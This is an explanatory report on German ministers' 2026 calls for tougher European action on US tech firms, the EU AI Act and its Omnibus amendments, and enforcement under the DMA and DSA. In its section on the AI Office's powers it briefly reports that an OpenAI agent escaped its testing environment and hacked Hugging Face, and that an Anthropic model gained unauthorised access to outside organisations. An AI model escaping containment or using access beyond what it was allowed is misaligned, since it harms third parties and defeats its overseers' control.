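# Lars Klingbeil's May 2026 call for Europe to go on the offensive in regulating AI

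## What did Klingbeil and Wildberger say?

On 26 May 2026 Lars Klingbeil, Germany's finance minister and vice chancellor, told foreign journalists in Berlin that Europe had to "go on the offensive" in its struggle with the leaders of American technology companies. He called for sensible regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and strong European companies, and said he did not want men like Elon Musk and Peter Thiel to decide the course of digitalisation. He was also open to a digital tax, which applies to a company's revenue from certain digital services in a place, regardless of its profit there. In the same weeks Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, called for Europe to build its own advanced AI model. The European Union was already revising its AI Act of 2024, a broad law that sets duties according to how risky a system or model is.

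### The two ministers

Klingbeil is a career politician. He studied political science in Hannover, worked in the constituency office of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, and has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2009, according to his official biography, Bundesregierung's *Lars Klingbeil*. He has chaired the centre-left Social Democratic Party (SPD) since 2021 and became finance minister on 6 May 2025. He is also vice-chancellor under Friedrich Merz, who leads the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU). The CDU governs with its Bavarian sister party and the SPD. The partners often quarrel. In August 2026, Klingbeil had to urge the coalition to unite after its latest disputes, as n-tv's *Vizekanzler setzt trotz Streit auf Reformen und Investitionen* (2026) reported.

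Wildberger belongs to the CDU and came to politics from business, where he last ran the electronics retailer Ceconomy. His Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation was created with the current government. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, Wildberger (2026) told the Bundestag on 7 May 2026 that the ministry had begun with seven people and an empty office and a year later had 550 staff from six other ministries.

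As finance minister, Klingbeil has a direct say over a digital tax and public money for computing centres. He has much less say over AI rules, because they are EU law, which the European Commission proposes.

### The press conference of 26 May

Germany's Foreign Press Association hosted the event, according to a Reuters photo caption in The Financial Express' *German finance minister proposes income tax cuts, higher rate for top earners*. Klingbeil's wording comes from one short English report by the German news agency DPA, *German minister* (2026), which other outlets used for their quotations. If he spoke German, as German ministers usually do even before the foreign press, the English quotations are DPA's translation. "Tech bros" is probably his own phrase, though, because he used it again in German in July.

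Klingbeil spoke about American tech power in answer to a question about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*; he had not come to announce an AI policy. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching, and the stated subject of this one is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released it on 25 May, the day before Klingbeil met the press.

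The German bishops built their presentation of the letter on its deliberately chosen date, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the founding text of modern Catholic social teaching. Speaking in Bonn as chair of the German Bishops' Conference, Wilmer (2026) said in *Würdigung der Enzyklika „Magnifica humanitas“* that Leo XIII was responding in 1891 to the upheavals of the industrial revolution, while Leo XIV is moved above all by the effects of digitalisation and AI. The Pope wants governments to regulate AI. Deutsche Welle's *Will Germany stand up to the big tech bros?* (2026), a podcast episode from later that week, summed up the letter as a "call for responsible AI regulation".

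None of Klingbeil's quoted words takes up the Pope's moral argument. Asked about the encyclical, he talked about power.

### Great potential and "sensible regulation"

He said very little about AI itself. DPA quoted two phrases, that the technology has "great potential" and that Europe needs "sensible regulation". The agency wrote in its own words that such regulation is a key challenge if Europe wants to avoid domination by the most powerful figures of the US tech world.

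"Sensible" could mean very different things in the German debate that spring. Merz, who had promised in April to take industrial AI out of the EU's rules (Edinger, 2026, *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*), could have used the same word. Klingbeil's leanings are clearer in a March 2026 speech text published by Table.Media, in which he called for fewer reporting duties and more liability in every field, with drastic penalties for anyone who breaks the law and gets rich at the public's expense. He called this a break with the approach so far. If he meant this for AI too, companies would face less paperwork before a product reaches the market and heavier consequences after it does harm. The AI Act mostly takes the opposite approach, since most of its duties apply in advance. But Klingbeil did not connect the two on 26 May, so applying the speech to his remarks on AI is a guess.

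### The political power of Musk and Thiel

Klingbeil next claimed that the "tech bros" hold enormous political power as well as economic power. His two examples, Musk and Thiel, fit that claim better than they fit the subject of AI, and he seems to have picked them for their politics. Musk owns an AI developer, xAI, along with Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X, but Thiel is mainly an investor. Neither man runs Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, whose AI products far more Europeans use.

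A year earlier, Daniel Voelsen of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament, had described those politics as a bargain between Donald Trump and the technology companies. In *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II*, Voelsen (2025) wrote that the president asks for loyalty and in return offers light regulation at home and forceful promotion of the companies' interests abroad. Musk put his money, his platform and his reputation as an entrepreneur behind the last phase of Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump rewarded him with a post as a "special government employee", which Musk used to start reshaping the federal administration.

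Musk and Trump fell out in public in mid-2025, after Voelsen wrote, but the rift did not last. In October 2026, Pforzheimer Zeitung's *US-Experte Hannes Vogel* (2026) reported that Musk was giving millions to the Republicans before the midterm elections and that Trump had presented him with the National Medal of Science.

Thiel's influence is less direct than Musk's. He backed Trump in 2016 with public appearances and money, but said in 2023 that he would stay out of the next campaign because he was disappointed with Trump's first term. For years he also promoted the career of J. D. Vance, whom Trump then made vice president. Voelsen concluded that this gives Thiel direct access to the centre of the US government, but conceded that public information is not enough to establish why Trump picked Vance. Such access is much harder to measure than Musk's campaign spending. Germans also know Thiel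 as a co-founder of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Several German police forces use its software, which was a subject of controversy in Berlin in May 2026.

Musk had also intervened in Germany, declaring his support for the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) during the campaign for the Bundestag election of February 2025. In January he hosted a live conversation on X with its lead candidate, Alice Weidel. Leibniz-HBI's *Elon Musk, the AfD and the Agenda-Setting of the Radical Right* (2025) reported ten days before the vote that Weidel and her party had repeatedly drawn heavy media attention in those weeks. The AfD came second with 20.8 percent, and Klingbeil's SPD came third.

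It is unclear how many votes Musk moved, because polls had the AfD not far below that level before he endorsed it. But he clearly tried to influence the election, and Klingbeil was not alone in objecting. A week before Klingbeil's press conference, Katharina Dröge, co-leader of the opposition Greens in the Bundestag, accused Musk of quite openly using X to influence elections in Europe, including Germany's. In *Wie wir im digitalen Raum endlich unabhängiger werden*, Dröge (2026) called for Europe to finally enforce fair rules for the platforms.

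### Europe as the "battleground"

Klingbeil said Europe "has become the battleground" because the companies know that, with the possible exception of the United States, "Europe is the only place that can effectively enact political regulation". His reasoning seems to be that companies focus their political effort where rules could actually bind them, and that few governments have both a market too valuable to abandon and the legal machinery to regulate it. On this reading, the companies focus on Brussels because Washington is on their side and the remaining threat of regulation comes from the EU.

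Some of the record supports this. Voelsen noted that many of the EU's digital rules affect American companies in practice because those companies dominate the European market. He also recalled that Vance, while campaigning in 2024, had asked why the United States should protect Europeans through Nato if they dared to regulate companies like X. He expected no binding global rules while Trump is in office, which leaves regulation to individual countries and regions. The journalist Hannes Vogel later made Klingbeil's point from the tech billionaires' perspective, saying in an interview with the Pforzheimer Zeitung that they see Europe as the main enemy.

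Taken literally, though, the claim is wrong about China, which regulates its technology companies closely and has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. It is more plausible if Klingbeil meant places that can regulate *American* companies, since China has kept most of their online services out. Even then, he was speaking of what Europe can do, and did not discuss whether it will do so when Washington threatens to retaliate.

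### European companies and a digital tax

"I want us to have strong European players," Klingbeil said, directly after naming Musk and Thiel. He did not say which part of the industry he meant or who would fund such players.

Klingbeil had been more concrete two months earlier. In his major reform speech at the Bertelsmann Foundation in Berlin in March, *Reforms for a strong Germany*, Klingbeil (2026) said the year would "require courage". In the text from that month published by Table.Media, he considered targeted tariffs to protect domestic companies, and requirements to buy European or manufacture locally in strategic industries. He also suggested that where Europe has fallen behind technologically, governments could require foreign companies to form joint ventures with domestic ones to do business in the European market. China long imposed that condition on foreign carmakers. Applying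 it to American cloud or AI companies would be much more aggressive than anything he said on 26 May.

DPA did not quote Klingbeil directly on the tax, reporting only that he was "open to the suggestion". That wording leaves it unclear who had made the suggestion, and being open to a tax is weaker than proposing one. Three weeks earlier, his parliamentary group had demanded a digital tax to secure the future of the media in Germany and Europe, in a press release for World Press Freedom Day, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Tag der Pressefreiheit* (2026). Klingbeil, who chairs the party and whose ministry would have to draft a German version of the tax, was therefore more cautious than the SPD's parliamentary group.

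### What the reports added

Many readers will have seen a stronger version of Klingbeil's statement than the one he gave. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah added its own opening sentence to DPA's text. Its article, *Germany urges Europe to take 'offensive' approach on AI regulation* (2026), describes him as calling for "a more aggressive and coordinated approach" and warning that Europe could fall behind global powers. Neither appears in his quoted words. He came closer to the "coordinated" part in July, when he called for a united Europe in digital matters on the margins of a Franco-German ministerial meeting, according to a press release on his interview with the broadcaster phoenix, *Müssen dem Denken der Tech Bros aus den USA etwas entgegensetzen* (2026) (roughly, "We must counter the thinking of the tech bros from the USA").

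DPA quoted Klingbeil as saying, "This is a battle ... and one where we must really go on the offensive". The agency's own opening line described this as an offensive on regulating AI. That is a fair reading, because the remark about Europe's power to regulate comes just before the quote in the report. But Klingbeil said he did not want Musk or Thiel to decide the future of "digitalization", which covers social networks, online markets and cloud computing as well as AI. The background at the end of DPA's report also suggests a broader subject. It mentions the Commission's investigations of Apple, Google, Meta and X, which have mostly been about competition and the conduct of platforms, with AI models playing a small part.

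Klingbeil did not name any law to pass, tighten or defend. His quoted remarks don't show whether he wanted to keep the AI Act unchanged, which was the question about AI rules under debate in Brussels in spring 2026.

### Wildberger's call

Wildberger made his call separately, in an interview with the business daily Handelsblatt. He backed a European "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and argued that "Security is not only military". He said Germany was already in talks with several European partners. He wanted a structure that would eventually pay for itself, but did not rule out state help with the first computing capacity.

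The interview was public by 1 June 2026, when osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model* had been published. Wildberger had already raised the theme by 8 May, when German newspapers were reporting that he had warned on the television talk show *Maybrit Illner* about the misuse of surveillance software and had called for European solutions, according to headlines collected by Ground News (2026). Neither DPA nor Daily Sabah mentioned him in connection with Klingbeil's press conference, and there is no sign that the two ministers planned a joint initiative.

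Klingbeil, the chairman of the Social Democrats, and Wildberger, a Christian Democrat who came from business, share much of the diagnosis. In September Wildberger told Peters (2026), in *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig*, that he found Thiel's ideas extremely far-fetched and was shocked that Germany was only now recognizing its dependence on American technology companies.

Their calls covered rules, tax and capacity. Klingbeil wanted rules but did not say which ones. He committed himself least to the tax, although it was the closest of the three to his own job. Both ministers wanted Europe to have its own capacity, meaning companies, computing power and models, and Wildberger had the more definite plan for it.

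## What AI rules did Europe already have, and how were they changing?

Nineteen days before Klingbeil called for an offensive, the EU agreed to delay and narrow its main AI law. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, reached a political deal on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act of 2024. The deal delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI by at least a year. It barely changed the duties of the mostly American companies that build the most powerful models.

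### How the AI Act works

The Act bans a few practices outright, including manipulating people in harmful ways, scoring them on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and scraping images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans have applied since February 2025.

High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's requirements apply to them. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make sure a human can oversee the system. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties.

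A third set of rules covers transparency. Companies that offer chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The Act imposes hardly any duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

All these categories depend on what a system is for. That works badly for a general-purpose AI model, which can write a love letter or screen a job application. The legislators therefore placed separate duties on the companies that develop such models, regardless of how customers use them. The duties are heavier if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is advanced enough that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

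Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while one with twice as many parameters would be well above it. The threshold is crude, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger, older one. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model is an exception.

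### Who enforces what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only supervisor of general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and much police and border technology. National authorities supervise nearly everything else.

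| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | National authorities or AI Office, depending on the system |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 | National authorities or AI Office, depending on the system |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
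| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older generators had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output | National authorities or AI Office, depending on the system |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

### An American frontier model under the Act

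Suppose an American company with an annual worldwide turnover of €40 billion wants to offer a new frontier model in the EU in early 2027. It needs no licence or official approval to release the model, but its duties start well before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations, and it must appoint a representative in the EU.

The company must then write a technical file on how it trained and tested the model. It has to give this file to the AI Office on request, and a shorter version to businesses that build products on the model. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply to nearly all general-purpose models.

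Because the model counts as a systemic risk, the company must also test it, including by having people attack it to see what it can be made to do. It must assess and reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't say which tests are good enough, but a voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Under it, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security in 2025, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that they do.

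If the AI Office has doubts, it can request documents, test the model itself and order the company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or take it off the European market. The highest fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For this company, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

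The company's chatbot also falls under the transparency rules, and the AI Office supervises it too. If a German employer uses the model to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk, and a German authority supervises the employer. The high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027.

### Has the Commission used its powers?

The EU's AI Office has used its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, though so far only to ask questions. The powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". The questions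 were about security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The powers arrived just after a month of security incidents involving AI models. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

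The Commission's tone became sharper in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the two incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (summarised in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). In November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

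By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months is not long for a regulator, and the AI Office has always described informal talks with companies as its first choice. But nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether it would fine a large American company under the AI Act, let alone withdraw a popular model.

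The Commission may also lose in court. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2 is a likely difficulty because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped during testing. The Commission could answer that some duties clearly begin earlier, since a company must notify it of a very large model during development. If the exemption covers such cases, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for months with little European oversight.

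The AI Office is also limited by its staff. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The two figures cover slightly different jobs, but the gap is large. The Omnibus now obliges the EU to give the office "adequate resources" but doesn't specify an amount.

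### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Talks stalled in late April 2026 over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

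The best-known change is to the deadlines. The adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postpones the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Further copies of the same model are exempt too. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The later start date exempts another 16 months' worth of products. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

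Most of the AI Act will not apply to AI in industrial machines, which will instead fall under the EU's machinery regulation. This is part of what Merz wanted for industrial AI. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and offer a consistent level of protection, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. How much manufacturers gain will depend on how the Commission writes these requirements.

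The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons other than safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies must still help their staff learn about AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Several concessions for small businesses now extend to somewhat larger ones.

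Other parts make the law stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can easily and repeatedly make such images with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This matters for Musk in particular. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images made with his chatbot Grok appeared on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

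The AI Office also gained power. The Omnibus specifies that the office can inspect the European premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, seal their records, and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. The daily limit is 5 percent of average daily income or turnover, which would be about €5.5 million for the company with €40 billion a year.

### Retreat or repair?

Critics can fairly call this a retreat. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal* (2026) describes the deal as the first significant rollback of EU digital rules under pressure from industry and member states. A wiki is a weak source for what moved the negotiators, but the European Commission's own account, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), similarly presents the Omnibus as part of an agenda to make Europe more competitive. The high-risk rules, the largest part of the Act, have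 not yet applied to anyone.

The official justification for the delay is that Europe wasn't ready. Companies are supposed to prove that they comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which spell out, for instance, how to test a system's accuracy. Those standards were late, and so were the national authorities. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their central contact point would be, although the deadline had been August 2025, according to 高. Parliament and the Council wrote in the new law that starting on time would have raised costs more than the original date justified. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the same reasons in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

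This is a good argument for the delay, though it is weaker because governments caused part of the problem by missing their own deadline. Without standards, companies have to guess what an inspector will accept, and large companies can afford more lawyers to help them guess than small ones can. The standards may also not be ready by December 2027. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. This makes an endless delay less likely but could leave companies without standards again next year.

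The delay was mostly a fix for late standards, but late standards are no reason to permanently narrow the definition of safety components or to take machinery out of most of the Act. Those changes modestly weakened the Act, and they look more like a deliberate choice to ask less of manufacturers, or at least to spare them from following two overlapping laws.

The Omnibus mainly gave relief to companies that make or use high-risk systems, including many European manufacturers, banks and employers, though American companies that sell such systems in Europe also benefit. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over frontier models. One could therefore consistently support both the Omnibus and a tougher line on American AI companies.

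Klingbeil named no law on 26 May, so it is unknown whether he held that position. Parliament and the Council had not yet voted on the deal, and his own government had a vote in the Council. In less than ten weeks, the Commission would also be able to fine developers of frontier models, including Musk's xAI.

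## Can Europe make American technology companies obey its rules?

Europe can make American technology companies obey its rules inside Europe, though it usually takes years and the companies negotiate many of the details. Since April 2025 the Commission has fined Apple, Meta, X and Google under the EU's two laws on large online platforms. Apple, Meta and Google have changed products or fees for European customers. Brazil and China have also made American companies obey their rules, and Britain has begun to, so Klingbeil went too far when he said that only Europe, and possibly the United States, can regulate effectively.

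### Why companies comply

The EU has about 450 million people, most of them well off by world standards. A company that dislikes its rules can leave, but it would usually lose far more revenue than it saved. The EU therefore doesn't need authority in the United States, because companies accept its conditions to keep doing business in Europe.

Sometimes American companies go further and follow EU rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. For example, the EU required new phones sold there to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024. Apple had opposed the rule, but in 2023 it switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide, presumably because making two versions would have cost more.

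Bradford lists five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make separate versions for different markets.

AI services clearly meet the conditions on market size and consumers. OpenAI could not escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to what it offers in Europe. The EU's rules are also stricter than most. But the AI Office has not yet shown that it can enforce them against a company that resists.

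Whether AI companies can make separate versions depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is so expensive that hardly any company would train a second one for Europe, so rules about training data or safety tests probably affect the model that everyone uses. After training, a company can cheaply treat countries differently, for example by adding a label, switching off a feature or offering another privacy setting for European accounts only.

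Platforms have mostly chosen the cheaper option of changing their products only for EU users. Apple lets developers distribute iPhone apps directly from their websites only in the EU, and Meta designed its new advertising choice for EU users. American customers have gained little from either change.

### Keeping products out of Europe

A company can also delay a product in Europe or not release it there. Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but waited until December to open it to EU users. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act. Americans got the features that October and Europeans about five months later. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the versions that can process images excluded people and companies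 based in the EU.

Google has removed features from an existing product. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the company was having to "strip away" instant prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from European search results, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Rao's *Google is facing a $1 billion fine* (2026) reports that Google told Android Authority such changes had significantly reduced bookings. Google has an interest in making compliance look harmful, and the Commission asked it to treat competitors equally, which does not necessarily require removing anything. Still, many users would probably miss these features.

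Such delays give companies some bargaining power, since European customers may blame Brussels for the products they cannot get. But Threads and Apple Intelligence both reached Europe within months. Meta warned investors in early 2022 that a dispute over data transfers might force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe, but it never withdrew them.

### The two platform laws

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. It generally presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of rules, whereas under ordinary competition law the Commission would first have to show that a particular practice harms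 competition. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of competitors, and they must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover (Fortune, 2025), and the Commission can add daily penalties if a company still does not comply.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and risks to society. Other laws define what is illegal. Platforms must let users report illegal content and must explain why they remove posts. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their service could harm, for instance, children or elections, and reduce the risks they find. They must keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

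### The record so far

| Company | Decision | Fine | What the company changed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 23 April 2025, DMA: stopped apps from steering customers to cheaper offers | €500 million | New terms in June 2025, and again from October 2026 | Filed in July 2025; apparently pending |
| Meta | 23 April 2025, DMA: gave users no proper choice of a service that uses less of their data | €200 million | New choice of less personalised ads from January 2026 | Filed in 2025; apparently pending |
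| X | 5 December 2025, DSA: misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising archive, too little data for researchers | €120 million | Unclear | Filed in February 2026; pending |
| Google | 23 July 2026, DMA: favoured its own services in search and restricted app developers' offers | €460 million and €430 million | Tested new search layouts and changed its app store terms | Unclear whether Google has appealed |

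These fines are small for companies of this size. MacRumors' *Apple's Latest App Store Changes Satisfy EU, No More Fines Coming* (2025) put 5 percent of Apple's average daily revenue at about €50 million. That implies revenue of about €1 billion a day, so Apple's €500 million fine equals about half a day's revenue. Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* puts the legal maximum for Meta's fine at €15.2 billion, or 10 percent of turnover. The €200 million Meta was fined is therefore about 0.13 percent of a year's revenue, also roughly half a day's worth.

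A fine worth half a day's revenue is too small to make a company give up a profitable practice. Daily penalties are a more serious threat, because at €50 million a day Apple would have paid the equivalent of its original fine every ten days. The Commission never imposed them on Apple, although the company's terms remained in dispute for more than a year after the decision.

#### Apple

The dispute seems to have ended in August 2026, when Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU. A large developer that sells a digital item for €10 now keeps €7.40 if the customer pays through Apple's system, €8 with another payment system inside the app, and €8.50 if the app sends the customer to a website. It keeps €9.50 if the customer got the app outside Apple's store. Payment processing costs extra except in Apple's own system.

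Whether Apple gave way on its EU App Store fees depends on which earlier rate is compared with the new 26 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*, uses the old standard rate of 30 percent. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* uses the roughly 20 percent paid by developers who had already accepted Apple's special EU terms, which makes the new rate an increase. The gain is clearer for developers who distribute apps outside the App Store. Apple used to charge successful ones €0.50 for each first annual install, even of a free app, and now takes 5 percent of digital sales.

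The Commission welcomed the terms but said it would monitor how Apple applies them, according to MacTech (2026). On 8 July 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to the stricter DMA rules for iOS and the App Store, according to *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (Kitson, 2026). Apple can still appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

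#### Meta

Meta's case concerned a choice it gave European users from November 2023, which was to accept personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram or pay for a subscription. Meta's *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) argues that this was lawful because the Court of Justice had accepted in July 2023 that a company can obtain valid consent by offering a paid alternative. The Commission answered that a paid alternative is not enough under the DMA, which requires an equivalent service that uses less personal data.

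Meta added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024, but the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) found that it appeared late in the sequence of screens and its wording was unclear and not neutral. In December 2025 Meta promised to present the choice properly from January 2026. The European Commission (2025) called this the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's networks.

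Wolters Kluwer's critique objects to how the Commission reached both settlements. The Commission had written in its decision that Meta's power over its users made free consent impossible, and it has never explained how the new screens solve that problem. Without a formal decision on the new terms, competitors and consumer groups have little to challenge in court. The objection is serious, but the Commission got product changes sooner than it would have through litigation.

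Meta partly won a separate case in June 2026. The General Court annulled its gatekeeper status for Marketplace but upheld it for Messenger, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. The Commission had already dropped Marketplace from its list in 2025.

#### Google

Google's case shows how long a practice can continue after a fine. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under ordinary competition law for placing its own shopping service above others in search results. Nine years later, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) again included shopping among the services concerned. The DMA was meant to speed up enforcement and sets the Commission a target of 12 months for a decision, but this one took 28.

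Google has also proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer a search with AI-generated text, and is still discussing with the Commission how that would work. If these answers favour Google's own hotel or shopping services, the Commission could use the DMA against them without needing the AI Act.

#### X and Grok

The DSA covers AI when it is part of a platform, and the Commission's investigation of Grok on X is the main test. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, users spread on X at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that Grok had generated. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or closely enough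 related to it.

The Commission opened the investigation in January 2026 and had not finished it by early December, even though this should be an easy case because hardly anyone defends the content. Its earlier investigation of X took two years. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a decision that takes this long may concern a product that no longer exists.

The prospect of a fine is sometimes enough to get American technology companies to change their practices. In November 2026, Instagram and Facebook announced changes to how users report illegal content after the EU had threatened a penalty, according to dpa-AFX's *Änderungen bei Instagram und Facebook* (2026). On 3 December, in a separate investigation begun in April 2024, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated content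 to impersonate public figures (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

### American pressure

The Trump administration has treated this enforcement as an attack on American business. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels that they could get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium if they loosened their digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Siemens, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral.

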